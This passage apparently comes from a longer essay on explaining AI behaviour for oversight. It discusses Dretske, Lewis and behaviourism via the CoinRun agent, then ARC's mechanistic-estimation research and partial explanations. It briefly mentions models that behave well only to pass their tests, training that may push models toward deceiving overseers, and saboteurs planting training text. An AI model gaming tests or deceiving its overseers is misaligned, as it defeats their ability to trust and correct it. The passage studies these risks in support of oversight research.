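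Applied to the CoinRun agent, the argument runs as follows:

1. To explain why the agent runs past the coin, one has to explain why it has this habit and not the habit of seeking the coin.
2. The weights determine how the agent produces its habit. But a coin-seeking agent would have had weights too, and neither set of weights would show why training led to one habit and not the other.
3. What made the difference was the training, in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end and PPO strengthened whatever led there.
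4. Therefore, nobody can explain why the agent runs past the coin without its training history.

The agents that Koch and colleagues trained with a few moved coins are good experimental evidence for the claim about what made the difference, but a full explanation would also have to cover the network's own biases.

The opening premise is more doubtful, because it assumes that only one why-question can be asked about behaviour. An overseer who watches the agent run past a coin might ask why it did so. "It runs right wherever the coin is" answers the question to some extent, and a researcher could add which features drive the movement. That may be all the overseer needs to decide whether to stop the agent, even if the designer of the next agent needs more.

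Dretske's distinction doesn't clearly support the premise either. *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (Dretske, 2004) gives the example of a computer mouse, where moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement and the structuring causes are the hardware and programming conditions. These conditions are facts about the computer as it is now, even though engineers created them earlier. *Explaining Behavior* likewise counts both the background conditions and the earlier events that produced them as structuring causes. For the CoinRun agent, the structuring causes would therefore include the finished weights as well as the training, so studying the weights alone can give part of a structuring explanation.

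Critics have also objected, as Figdor (2003) reports in *Can mental representations be triggering causes?*, that Dretske explained why one type of internal state causes one type of movement, but not what the content of that state contributes on each particular occasion. Training histories have a comparable limitation. The 100,000 levels may explain why the CoinRun agent tends to jump at buzzsaws, but explaining a particular jump also requires knowing what was on the screen and how the network responded.

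### Explanation as information about causes

*Causal Explanation* (1986), by the philosopher David Lewis, seems at first to offer the historical view its strongest support. Its main thesis is that "to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history". A car crash, for instance, may be caused by an icy road, a bald tyre and a drunk driver, and each of these has causes of its own, such as the upbringing that made the driver reckless. Lewis calls the whole truth about this history the whole explanation of the crash. The whole explanation of an action by the CoinRun agent would certainly include the agent's training.

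A whole explanation would include far more than the training history. For a car crash, Lewis counts the availability of petrol and the birth of the driver's grandmother. Even a complete record of the training would leave out why the programmers wrote CoinRun and how the manufacturer made the computer's chips. Lewis thinks it very unlikely that anyone could ever know or convey a whole explanation. Answers to why-questions are always partial, but they can still be good.

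The activity inside the finished network just before an action is also part of that action's causal history. A researcher who traces a jump from the pixels through the layers to the output has therefore explained the jump, in Lewis's sense, without mentioning the training. So Lewis's thesis implies that an explanation that leaves out the training is incomplete but can still explain the action.

Lewis's treatment of contrasts helps to show which partial answer someone needs. Lewis once visited Melbourne rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington because a university in Melbourne had invited him. "I like places with good philosophy and plenty of trains" would have been a bad answer, because it would have been just as true of a visit to one of the other cities. Similarly, "it is good at dodging buzzsaws" doesn't explain why the CoinRun agent ran past the coin instead of taking it, since a coin-seeking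 agent would have dodged them too. "The coin was always at the end during training" and "its movement to the right hardly depends on where the coin is" both help explain the contrast, and a researcher can establish the second from the finished agent.

An explanation can also be general. Lewis notes that struck matches light for much the same reasons, however different their histories, so one can explain why matches light without tracing the history of each. Biderman and colleagues want something similar from a science of training. Such a science could explain why agents trained with a fixed landmark tend to pursue the landmark, and would be useful before anyone trains the next agent. But general explanations don't have to concern training. If many networks use the same mechanism to avoid obstacles, a description of that mechanism is general too.

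### Whether the past determines what a state represents

Some philosophers believe that history also matters because what an internal state represents depends on how the state came about. In their view, one can't say what a network detects or pursues without looking at its training history.

In Dretske's version of this view, one thing indicates another if the two reliably go together. An unusually wide tree ring indicates a year of strong growth, and in a dry region it may also indicate heavy rain. But an internal state represents something only if its function is to indicate that thing. According to Dretske, the state acquires this function when learning gives it control over a movement because of what it indicates.

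Lockery and Stich describe how this works for a rat that gets food if it presses a lever while a light is on. At first, the rat's internal states that indicate the light don't make it press the lever, but after enough rewards, one of them does. This happens only because the reward depends on the light, so the state now represents the light. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that machine learning systems meet Dretske's criteria for agency too, because they learn to produce outputs selectively in response to inputs.

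The CoinRun agent is a harder case than the rat because its training history fits two descriptions of its behaviour. Suppose one of its internal states responds to the end wall and makes the agent run towards it. During training, this state indicated both the wall and the coin, since they were always together. Only the coin brought a reward, so one could argue that the state gained control because it indicated the coin. In that case, the agent has the right goal but is mistaken about where the coin is. One could also argue that the state represents the wall, in which case the agent is right about where the wall is but has the wrong goal.

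An overseer might care about this difference, because an agent that was merely mistaken should turn back when it sees the coin somewhere else. The agent that Armstrong and colleagues tested jumped against the wall instead. This suggests that it was not merely mistaken, but the evidence comes from testing the finished agent, and the agent's training history could not have settled the question.

The best-known test of the general view is a thought experiment in Donald Davidson's *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987). Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and destroys Davidson, standing nearby. By coincidence, it also turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. This copy, Swampman, walks home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson held that Swampman can't recognise the friends, because it has never met them, and that its words mean nothing, because it never learned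 them. Many people find this hard to accept, since nobody who met Swampman could tell it from Davidson.

The same test applies to an agent. Suppose a fault in a computer's memory produced by chance the exact weights of a trained CoinRun agent. The accidental agent would make the same moves through the same computation. Hilton and colleagues edited the trained agent to blind it to buzzsaws, and it died more often. The same edit would have the same effect on the accidental agent. Yet if representation requires a history of learning, none of the accidental agent's internal states represents a buzzsaw.

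A defender of the historical view can accept this result. A deformed heart that can't pump is still a heart, and its evolutionary history makes it defective rather than merely different. Training may likewise provide a standard for saying that a detector is malfunctioning or that an agent has misunderstood something, which the accidental agent would lack. The defender can add that such accidents practically never happen, and that a real network that reliably dodges buzzsaws does so because some process selected it for doing so.

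This is a reasonable account of what we mean by "represents" and "malfunctions", but it doesn't help an overseer predict what the agent will do, since the two agents would behave identically. The broader reply, that fixed weights make the training history redundant for every practical purpose, is harder to defend, because an overseer rarely understands the weights well enough to do without other evidence.

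### The claim that history is the whole explanation

A much stronger claim comes from Mehdi Bugallo, an essayist whose work has been recommended on the blog of ABAI, an association of behaviour analysts. In 2026, Bugallo applied a form of radical behaviourism to artificial intelligence. Radical behaviourism is B. F. Skinner's psychology, which explains behaviour by the consequences that similar behaviour has had in the past. Bugallo holds that a system's learning mechanism, capacity, built-in structure and the contingencies it has experienced (which actions had which consequences in which situations) fully explain its behaviour. Bugallo considers it futile to trace the internal computation, because different internal structures could have produced the same behaviour.

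Reinforcement learning fits this view unusually well. Behaviourists rely on the law of effect, under which actions become more frequent when followed by good consequences and less frequent when followed by bad ones. PPO implements this law almost directly. For the CoinRun agent, Bugallo's list would contain PPO, the network's size and initial design, and the levels with their obstacles and rewards.

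Whether this list is enough depends on how detailed it is. If it includes the exact starting weights and every random choice, it amounts to the complete training recipe, which determines the agent but gives an overseer little idea of how it will behave. Without those details, it may not determine the agent. Biderman and colleagues cite several cases where changing only the random seed gave models different internal mechanisms and behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Saphra's text classifiers are another case.

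This also weakens the argument that tracing the computation is futile. Different structures can produce the same behaviour in training. Two CoinRun agents trained on the same levels with different seeds could both reach the coin every time and get the same rewards, even though one steers by the coin and the other by the wall. If someone then moves the coin, only the first agent will follow it. An overseer would therefore need to know about their internal structures. Bugallo could reply that the agents had different histories because their starting weights differed, but nobody could tell from two lists of random starting weights which agent would follow the coin.

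Unlike Bugallo, Biderman and colleagues care about internal structure as well as training history. They compare behaviourists who refused to theorise about internal representations to doctors who optimised treatments before anyone knew about germs. They think a science of training should explain how mechanisms form, which requires looking at the mechanisms.

Psychologists have raised a further objection to behaviourism that applies to some explanations of AI. In *Intentional Behaviorism Revisited*, Foxall (2008) grants that behaviourists predict and control behaviour well in the laboratory, but objects that they often explain behaviour outside it by assuming that a suitable learning history must exist. Nobody recorded the rewards and punishments of a person's childhood, so nobody can check this assumption. Foxall argues that inventing a plausible history will never produce testable knowledge.

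People can easily do the same with AI. If a chatbot flatters its users, someone may say that training must have rewarded flattery. That may well be true, but without evidence about the training it is a guess based on the behaviour it is meant to explain, and as much a just-so story as the ones Saphra criticises. The problem is less serious in principle for artificial agents than for people, because developers can record the training. But in practice, Saphra told Quanta Magazine, even companies that give researchers some access to a model's internals rarely share checkpoints from its training.

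Even a perfect training record may not show what an agent has learned. Foxall discusses an example from the philosopher Charles Taylor, in which a rat is rewarded for jumping towards a white card. If the card is on the right, the rat may have learned to jump towards white or to jump right, since both earn the same rewards. The experimenter can find out which it learned by moving the card, just as Koch and colleagues moved the coin.

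Foxall also quotes an analogy by Curtis Brown. Someone who wants to predict how a computer will respond to their typing could record which inputs led to which outputs, but they would do far better to form hypotheses about the program. For example, the hypothesis that the CoinRun agent simply moves right correctly predicts that it will keep going if the end wall becomes permeable. Nobody could have predicted this from the agent's record of rewards, because the end wall had been solid in every training level.

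## The view that a complete explanation exists and can be found

Some researchers hold that a complete explanation of an agent's behaviour exists and that people or their tools can find it. Any given hypothesis about the agent's program can be wrong or incomplete, but they see no reason why better hypotheses couldn't eventually account for everything the agent does. Philosophers have mostly defended the claim that a complete explanation exists, usually with arguments that would apply to any phenomenon. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for mathematical methods of making AI systems safe, is working on the assumption that both claims are true and has begun to produce results that others can check.

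### Complexity and explainability

In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) defend the "indefeasibility thesis", which holds that adding complexity to an explanation of something does not make that thing any less explainable. They apply it to four models of explanation from the philosophy of science. The oldest explains an event by deducing it from general laws and particular facts. For example, a steel ball moves across a table because magnets attract steel and someone has put a magnet nearby. The other models explain an event by statistical laws, by interacting physical processes, or by the parts of a mechanism and what they do.

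One can always add detail to the story about the ball, such as the friction of the table and the exact distance to the magnet. The deduction becomes longer and harder to follow, but it is still a deduction. Erasmus and colleagues argue that explanations under the other three models likewise remain explanations when detail is added.

Their main example is an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms by breast density. It learned from 41,479 images, and in a clinic it agreed with experts 90% of the time across four categories. To explain why it classified one image as "dense", one would list every weight, the connections between the layers, each pixel's value, and the rule that the network outputs the most probable category. The classification then follows by deduction. An explanation of why the CoinRun agent moved right on a given frame could take the same form.

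Nobody could absorb such a list, but Erasmus and colleagues reply that this is a failure of understanding, not of explanation. On their account, to understand something, a person needs an explanation and some further relation to it, which philosophers often call grasping it. They use "interpretation" for turning one explanation into another that people can understand more easily.

If an agent's weights and the code that runs them count as a complete explanation, the claim that one exists is very easy to satisfy. An engineer who asks for an explanation usually has both already.

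Páez replies in *Axe the X in XAI* that the thesis is either trivial or false. It is trivial if "explanation" means the causes themselves, whether or not anyone can describe them, because every output of a network has causes. Erasmus and colleagues also reject this reading, since people who call for explainable AI are not asking for explanations in that sense. Páez thinks the thesis is false if it means that someone can always give a true description of how the network reached its output.

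Páez's most convincing argument concerns laws. Carl Hempel, who developed the deductive model, required laws to be general and did not count a summary of particular facts as a law. A list of weights is a summary of particular facts about one network. The output follows from the list, but Hempel's model requires the premises to include a law.

Páez also argues that nobody can verify which weights produced an output, because many different settings of the weights give equally good predictions. This is a problem for an auditor who sees only the outputs, but a developer can open the file and read the weights.

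When Hilton and colleagues edited a CoinRun network so that it could no longer detect buzzsaws, the agent died far more often. On theories that define a cause by what would happen if one changed it, this result is enough to answer a further objection, that talk of causes inside a network is only an analogy because the layers pass on numbers and not physical quantities. Páez agrees that such a theory would suit networks better than the four models do.

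Páez would rather give up the word "explanation" here and aim for understanding, which people demonstrate through successful use. Someone who understands a system can say what would happen if things were different, or can repair, improve or exploit the system. By this standard, a person who has the CoinRun agent's weights understands very little until they can predict that the agent will run past a coin that has moved.

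The philosopher Yunus Prasetya raised a different objection to the thesis, based on Philip Kitcher's view that science explains by deriving many facts from a few patterns of argument. Newton's theory does this well, but a derivation that needs millions of weights to account for one network's outputs does it badly. Erasmus and Brunet reply in *Interpretability and Unification* (2022) that a derivation that unifies little is still an explanation, though a poor one. They add that some tools, such as the analysis of gradient descent (the usual method of adjusting weights in training), apply to many networks.

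The board game Go is useful for comparing these positions because programs now play it far better than people and sometimes choose moves that experts struggle to explain. In *Explaining Go*, Garrett (2023) asks what the leading theories of explanation imply about moves played by programs such as AlphaGo and KataGo. Garrett concludes that Go is further from being explainable than other domains, and that a Go program is unlikely to give explanations that meet four common principles for explainable AI. This does not contradict the indefeasibility thesis, because Erasmus and colleagues could accept both that every move has an explanation and that Go players will find most of these explanations useless.

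A more demanding version of the view is that a network contains implicit explanations, which are better than a long list and which researchers can extract and understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) propose this in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They want these explanations to describe causes and mechanisms, and to be falsifiable. Researchers can support the proposal only by extracting such explanations, not by arguing about what the word "explanation" means.

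### Explanations written for algorithms

ARC also expects to find structure inside networks, but it does not expect people to understand it. The explanations described in ARC's *Competing with sampling* are written in a formal language and may be as long and as incomprehensible as the network itself. An algorithm would use such an explanation to predict what the network does. The proofs that a readable explanation must leave something out don't count against this programme, because its explanations don't have to be readable.

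The programme rests on ARC's no-coincidence principle. Suppose a rough calculation suggests that a network should answer "yes" to half of all inputs, but it answers "yes" to 90% of them. ARC holds that some structure in the network must account for the difference. The explanation should also be short, not much longer than a statement of what it explains.

The best evidence for the principle comes from mathematics and physics, where people have eventually explained most patterns that first looked like coincidences. The principle is still a conjecture, and a researcher who left ARC in January 2025 has said that some cases worried the team. One was the Hadamard conjecture, that for every size divisible by four there is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected it to be true, but the team had looked for a simple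 reason why and had not found one.

The practical aim is to estimate how often an agent will do something catastrophic, including things so rare that no test would catch them. Suppose a detector labels an output catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. If each condition holds independently for one input in a million, all three hold for one input in 10^18. A tester who tried random inputs would need about 10^18 to expect one catastrophe. Someone who knew the structure could estimate each condition's probability from about a million inputs and multiply the results, using about three million inputs in all.

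This saving depends on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, catastrophes would happen once in a million inputs, a trillion times as often as the estimate. An explanation of the network would have to establish how the conditions are related, and in a trained agent the relationship could easily be more complicated than either full independence or perfect coincidence.

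### The matching sampling principle

Since 2025, ARC has measured its progress against the simple method of running the network on random inputs and averaging the outputs. The expected squared error of this average is the variance of the output divided by the number of runs, so with 10,000 runs the typical error is a hundredth of the output's standard deviation.

The matching sampling principle says that an algorithm with a good explanation should do at least as well at the same cost. Write θ for the network's weights, π for the explanation and G for the estimating algorithm. The network M takes a context c and an input x and produces a number. For a game-playing agent, c might be the level, x the random draws that decide its moves, and the number 1 if the agent reaches the coin and 0 if it does not. The tolerance ε sets the accuracy, and sampling would need 1/ε² runs to reach it. The condition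 on accuracy is:

average over c of (G(θ, π, c, ε) − average over x of M(c, x))² ≤ ε² × average over c of the variance of M(c, x)

ARC conjectures that for every network design there is one algorithm that works for every setting of the weights, provided it is given a suitable explanation for that setting. The algorithm must take at most a constant multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times, and the explanation must be at most a constant multiple of the length of the weights.

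Without the context c, someone could work out the right answer in advance and give it as the explanation. If c can take 2^100 values, no explanation of the permitted length can hold all the answers.

The estimate must also be "mechanistic", a word that ARC admits it can't yet define. Roughly, the algorithm must never rely on behaviour it hasn't examined being similar to behaviour it has. ARC illustrates this with the question of how many numbers below 2^30 (about a billion) have an even number of prime factors. Each number that does scores +1, and every other number scores −1. If someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds 520 even cases and 480 odd ones, the total is +40. A sampling algorithm would divide 40 by 1,000 to get an average score of 0.04, and so estimate that about 52% of all the numbers are even cases.

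A mechanistic estimator starts by assuming that the two kinds are equally common and that one number's score is no evidence about another's. It treats the 40 as a fact about only those 1,000 numbers, divides by a billion, and estimates almost exactly 50%, which is much closer to the truth in this case.

The same caution can produce absurd answers. Suppose a network outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs, and the algorithm has no explanation beyond a rough initial guess of 0. The algorithm must then assume that every other input gives 0. ARC accepts this because, if the network always outputs 1, there should be a short reason, and the explanation should include it.

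Another of ARC's examples combines an explanation with brute-force calculation. A circuit takes 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1. A rough calculation puts its average output at 0.5, but the true average is about 0.49. Detecting the difference by sampling takes around 10,000 runs. If only the first ten bits affect the output, and the explanation includes this fact, the algorithm can run the circuit once for each of the 1,024 combinations of those bits and get the exact average.

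With only 512 runs, the algorithm can check half the combinations and assume that the rest split evenly. If the outputs follow no pattern, its typical error is about 1.1 percentage points, compared with about 2.2 for a sampler with 512 runs. Because this gain is modest, ARC aims only to match sampling in general, but hopes to beat it by a wide margin on trained networks, which should have far more structure than this circuit.

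The explanation in this example does not include the figure of 49%, which the algorithm finds by counting. There is no reason why 49% of the combinations give a 1 and not 51%, because the circuit just happened to turn out that way. A complete explanation in ARC's sense therefore describes the structure without giving a reason for every detail, and accidental details like this one are calculated.

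### Building the explanation during training

An overseer can use an explanation only if they can find it, so ARC has a second version of the principle, in which an explaining algorithm runs alongside training. It receives the same random numbers as the training algorithm, takes at most a fixed multiple of the training time, and adds to the explanation as training adds structure to the weights. If it took as long as training, a developer would need twice as much computing time to produce an explained agent as an unexplained one.

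ARC's reason for watching the training is that the finished network might be too scrambled to analyze. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no feasible analysis of its code will reveal more than its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled in this way, studying the finished network would be hopeless, but an algorithm that observed each structure as it formed would not face this problem. The hardness proofs of Simas and of Adolfi and colleagues do not rule out such an algorithm, since they concern an analyst who has only the finished system.

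This brings ARC's position close to that of researchers who say that nobody can explain an agent without its training history, though they disagree about what the history is for. ARC sees it as a way to find out how the finished network works, so a researcher who already had the right explanation would not need it.

The explaining algorithm may have to record at least one kind of fact without being able to prove it. Suppose training consists of trying huge numbers of random networks and keeping the one with the most unusual average output. An algorithm that tracked the training could record that the chosen network is an outlier, but nobody could confirm this from the weights without a lot of computation. ARC accepts an estimator that relies on this unproven record, as long as the estimator's predictions are accurate on average over many training runs.

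It is still unclear what such an explanation would look like for a reinforcement learning agent. ARC discusses AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, so its training recipe is short but very slow to run. ARC tentatively suggests that a series of programs, each longer and faster than the last, might fill the gap between the recipe and the weights.

### What ARC has shown so far

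ARC's clearest result concerns untrained networks. In 2026, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported a method for estimating the average output of a multilayer perceptron, one of the simplest kinds of neural network, without running it. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds them up and replaces any negative result with zero. The weights in this study were random, and the inputs were drawn at random from the bell-shaped normal distribution.

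The method uses summaries called cumulants, which describe how the numbers in each layer vary. For example, if the input to a unit follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the unit's average output is about 0.40, because it turns negative inputs into zeros. The units also vary together, so the method tracks their covariances and more complicated correlations among three or more units. It starts with the cumulants of the input, which are known exactly, uses them to approximate those of the first layer, and continues layer by layer to the output. Keeping more cumulants makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation.

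For a network with n units per layer and a fixed number of layers, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach an error of ε. ARC's method takes time proportional to n/ε², which is n times faster, provided ε is small enough relative to the width. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, ARC's best algorithms beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and in some cases reached the same accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

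The results for rare events are more directly relevant to oversight. A tester who runs a network N times learns almost nothing about events much rarer than one in N. With about the same amount of arithmetic, ARC's method sometimes estimated, to within 30%, probabilities a hundred times smaller than one in N.

These gains are in the number of arithmetic operations. In running time, the algorithms were often slower than sampling, because the researchers had not seriously tried to optimize them for speed. The method also works less well as layers are added, and nobody has yet matched sampling for random networks whose depth grows in proportion to their width. ARC has competitive methods for some other problems involving random objects, but those problems are even less like explaining a game-playing agent.

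Nobody has extended the result to trained networks, and ARC states that the method relies on random weights. In a random network, the simpler correlations matter most and the algorithm can safely drop the rest. Training can make a complicated correlation important, and an algorithm that drops it will get the wrong answer without warning. ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction, where the random network is the starting case and each training step would require a matching update to the explanation. So far, ARC has completed part of the starting case and outlined the rest.

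The closest ARC had come by late 2025 was a network with one very wide hidden layer, in which training changed only the final set of weights. ARC reported substantial progress on this case but not a solution. In its 2026 overview, ARC admitted that it did not fully understand any non-trivial problem in which structure has to be identified and passed to the estimator. The CoinRun agent is far more complex than these cases, because training changed all its layers and its inputs are images from a level generator.

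ARC's executive director considers it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but sees a less than 50% chance that finding the explanation takes little more work than finding the phenomenon. The director gives ARC's most ambitious goals about a 10% chance of success before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. The former researcher who raised the Hadamard conjecture puts that chance at about zero. Even supporters, then, argue that the approach is worth trying without predicting that it will work.

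### Facts that come from outside the network

The former researcher worried most about facts that a network has simply picked up from its data. Given the word "Barack", the language model GPT-2 continues with "Obama". The full reason includes the 2008 election and everything that led to it, none of which is inside the network. The network has only learned that "Obama" usually followed "Barack" in the training text. ARC's researchers call this an empirical regularity.

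If an explanation may take some facts as given, someone has to decide which ones. "The model behaves well whenever the prompt tells it to" is a regularity in the model's test data, but an explanation that took it as given would be useless, because it would also fit a model that behaved well only to pass its tests. The former researcher saw no clear way to separate the facts an explanation may take as given from those it may not.

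Explaining too much is also a danger. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned anything that connects them. A search for the best explanation might use all its resources rediscovering gravity, which plays no part in how the model works, and have none left for the facts that matter to safety. In early 2025, ARC planned to score explanations to direct the search to the right places, but nobody knew how to design such a score.

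A complete explanation is even harder to find for agents that use tools. If an agent solves problems by running code or searching the web, an explanation of its success has to cover why the code interpreter works and what is on the web, and the agent's weights don't contain all of that information.

ARC replied in 2026 that it had changed its mind about what can be explained. Its researchers had once thought that an explanation of a chess program might have to accept "a queen is worth nine pawns" as a brute fact. That was alarming because one might then also accept "the model tells the truth" without explanation. They now hold that everything in a purely computational system can be explained, and that brute facts enter only with data from an unknown source. Given the rules, the program and its opponent, one should be able to work out how much losing a queen reduces the program's chances of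 winning, more accurately than by playing out a set of games.

On this account, the search no longer requires deciding what deserves an explanation. The explanation covers all the structure that training put into the weights, and the estimator handles unstructured details by running longer, as it did with the 1,024 combinations.

ARC accepts that an explanation still needs data from the world, since nobody can deduce how often people ask a chatbot for homework help or relationship advice. ARC would let the explanation learn such facts from samples and then derive the model's behaviour from them mechanistically. It treats the model differently from the data because training has pushed the model's weights towards whatever looks good to us, and possibly towards deceiving us, while no such pressure has acted on the natural processes that produce the data.

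ARC also wants the facts taken as given to be as simple as possible. "Obama" following "Barack" is a simple fact that takes up a tiny part of the model. "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model, because stating it requires specifying the model. A search that favored simple facts would therefore take the first as given and look for an explanation of the second.

This answer is better than the one ARC had in 2025 because it replaces a judgement about importance with an explicit distinction. But it is only a plan, and ARC has spent little time on it. The assumption that nothing in the data is meant to manipulate us is also doubtful for a model trained on the internet. People wrote much of that text to persuade their readers, other AI models generated some of it, and a saboteur could plant text to influence any model trained on it.

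The CoinRun agent was trained in a simulator, so code determines everything about the agent and its training, including the coin's position at the right-hand end of the levels. If ARC is right, there is an explanation of the agent that an algorithm could use to calculate how often it will get a coin that has been moved. Armstrong and colleagues measured this rate for their agent by running it on thousands of levels. Deriving the rate from the weights with no more computation would be strong evidence for ARC's view. If years of effort failed to produce such a derivation, ARC could not attribute the failure to the complexity of the real world.

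An agent trained on the world is different, but less so than it may seem. Given an exact prompt, a language model's weights determine the probability of every possible next word, including "Obama". Someone could in principle trace every step of that calculation without knowing any history. The brute facts matter when an overseer asks why training led the weights to associate the prompt with "Obama", whether the model's answers are true, or how often it will fail in use. The answers depend on what people write and ask, and on what the agent's tools return.

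The best explanation of such an agent would therefore give its failure rate on the condition that the world is like the samples. An explanation of a warehouse robot trained entirely in a simulator would need the same condition once the robot left the simulator. One might derive from code alone how the robot responds to every possible camera image, but someone would still have to go to the warehouse to find out which images it will see.

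## The view that partial explanations are enough for oversight

The person who goes to the warehouse may only need to know whether the robot will stop when someone steps in front of it. On the fourth view, most oversight involves particular questions like this one, and an explanation is good enough if it answers them. Suzuki and Wang recommend partial explanations because they think complete ones are out of reach, but others hold the view for reasons that would apply even if a complete explanation were available.

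### What an overseer needs to know

*Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, an article on a statistics blog, treats explanations as a means to an end. An explanation is useful if it helps someone learn a fact their decision depends on. Overseers make several kinds of decisions, which depend on different facts.

An overseer who wants to predict what an agent will do in a new situation needs a rule that still holds there. For example, knowing that the CoinRun agent moves right wherever the coin is lets an overseer predict that it will often miss a coin that has moved, but not when it will jump. An explanation used to look for faults only has to suggest something worth testing. It can be rough or even wrong, because a wasted test usually takes little effort.

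Someone who wants to contest a decision needs to know which facts about their case changed the outcome. An engineer correcting an agent often needs to know more than that, because they have to work out what to change. Koch and colleagues, for example, needed an idea of how their agent's fault arose in order to reduce it by changing the training levels.

Stopping an agent requires the least explanation. An overseer needs a dependable sign that something is wrong and good evidence that the agent won't interfere with the off switch.

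### Railton's ideal text

Philosophers of science noticed long ago that the explanations people give are far from complete. According to Railton's *Probability, Explanation, and Information* (1981), a full explanation of a chance event would contain a law derived from theory, the relevant facts, the probability that follows from them, and a statement that the event happened. Scientists seldom supply all this. If asked why a Geiger counter is clicking near a rock, they say that the rock contains uranium.

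Railton calls the full account the ideal text. For the Geiger counter, it would also describe the radioactivity of uranium, alpha decay and the mechanics of the counter. A statement provides explanatory information if it would help someone who had never seen the ideal text to answer questions about it correctly. Explanations therefore lie on a continuum. "The muon decayed because it was unstable" is near the bottom, the remark about uranium is a little higher, and the accounts in physics textbooks are near the top.

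By this standard, "it moves right, wherever the coin is" explains why the CoinRun agent missed the coin, because it gives a central part of the ideal text. But an explanation's place on the continuum doesn't reliably indicate how useful it is. A correct list of a thousand of the network's weights would also answer many questions about the ideal text, but an overseer could do nothing with it. Railton admitted that he had no worked-out account of this kind of information, so an overseer can't use the theory to determine how much is enough.

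Another of Railton's examples applies to agents that choose their actions at random. A weedkiller cuts a plant's chance of surviving the next day from 99.99% to 5%, and one of the sprayed plants survives. The explanation is that it had a 5% chance and was lucky. If the process really is random, there is no further reason why the plant survived. Likewise, if an agent turns left at a junction where its policy gave that move a 5% chance, the network contains no further reason for the turn, because a random number generator selected it. An overseer should ask why the network gave the move a 5% chance and whether that is too high.

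### Explaining an agent by its aims

In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli argues that people can often judge an automated decision from an explanation that leaves out nearly everything about the network. The explanation should describe the system as if it had beliefs and aims, which keeps the explanation short and meaningful. It should also let people predict the system's outputs significantly better than chance, including on inputs the system hasn't seen before.

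The argument rests partly on a comparison with people. When a council bans tall buildings, people want to hear the two or three considerations that persuaded the majority, and don't ask for scans of the councillors' brains. Zerilli thinks networks are unlikely to be more complex than brains, and sees no reason to demand a fuller explanation from a machine than from a person doing the same job, unless something about the machine calls for it.

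Zerilli also draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who recommended treating a chess computer as a player that knows the rules and wants to win. An observer can then rank the 20 or 30 legal moves and expect the computer to play one of the best few, without knowing anything about its circuits. Successful predictions are evidence that the beliefs and aims attributed to the system match what drives it.

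Zerilli's most convincing example is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The explanation "it treats snow as a sign of a wolf" describes only a tiny part of how the network works, but it is enough to dismiss the classification as unjustified.

Zerilli suggests attributing to a system whatever beliefs and desires would make sense for a person doing the same task, but this can misidentify a reinforcement learning agent's aim. A person playing CoinRun would want the coin, and "it wants the coin" predicts the agent's behaviour well until someone moves the coin. Zerilli was writing mainly about systems that learn from labelled examples, and considered it safe to assume that they had no ulterior motives. But the overseer of a trained agent is often trying to find out what it pursues. After a test, the overseer can replace "it wants the coin" with "it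 wants to go right", but that correction comes mostly from the test rather than from considering what a person would want.

Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, raises the more basic objection that current methods don't give a system's reasons at all. Philosophers have two main kinds of theory about what it is to give someone's reasons. On one, reasons are states that dispose a person to act and involve seeing something as counting in favour of the action. Graff finds it unclear how the states of an opaque network could do this. On the other, to give someone's reasons is to show their decision in a positive light from their own perspective. This requires being able to say why a consideration mattered to them, and assuming they have concerns we would recognise. Graff argues that neither opaque networks nor the methods for explaining them meet these conditions.

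Zerilli could reply that "belief" and "desire" here mean only whatever plays the same role in predicting the system's behaviour. That is fair, but the words can still mislead. An overseer told that the agent "wants the coin" will probably expect it to turn back for a coin it has missed. Saying that its movement to the right hardly depends on the coin doesn't encourage that expectation. Graff recommends treating these methods as giving other kinds of explanation, such as causal ones, partly because talk of reasons may lead users to rely on a system too much. Overseers need causal information anyway to predict and correct agents.

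*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* points out a further problem with the comparison to people. People who give reasons for a decision tend to hold themselves to those reasons later, so hearing the reasons makes their future conduct easier to predict. When a separate program explains a network's decisions, its explanations do not constrain what the network does later in this way.

Zerilli's claim is also narrower than the view that partial explanations are enough for oversight, because it concerns only whether a decision was justified. Overseers of agents also have to prevent malfunctions and improve the system, and Zerilli accepts that these tasks may require a much deeper understanding of how it works.

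### Trusting an agent because of its record

Some philosophers think people can trust a system's outputs without any explanation of them. Durán and Formanek (2018) argued in *Grounds for Trust* that people are justified in trusting a computer simulation's results if the process that produced them is reliable. Durán and Jongsma later applied this theory, called computational reliabilism, to medical AI. The philosopher Alex John London reached a similar conclusion from the history of medicine, noting that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked.

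Reliability in this theory involves more than a high test score. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, describes a program that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. The program might do well on a test, but it would not count as reliable, because experts know that the shape of a face does not indicate criminality.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations can't substitute for reliability. If a tool explains a network, one needs a reason to trust the tool, then a reason to trust whatever justifies that trust, and so on. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, replies that this regress need not start, because some explanations correctly describe part of a system's behaviour. For instance, if a tool identifies a change to the input that would alter the output, one can make the change and check whether the output changes.

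*A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (Robbins, 2019) argues that the demand for explainable AI is misdirected, because the need for an explanation depends on the decision and the harm it could do, not on the kind of system that made it. A rejected loan applicant should get an explanation whether a person or a program rejected them, but nobody is harmed if a program can't explain its moves in a board game.

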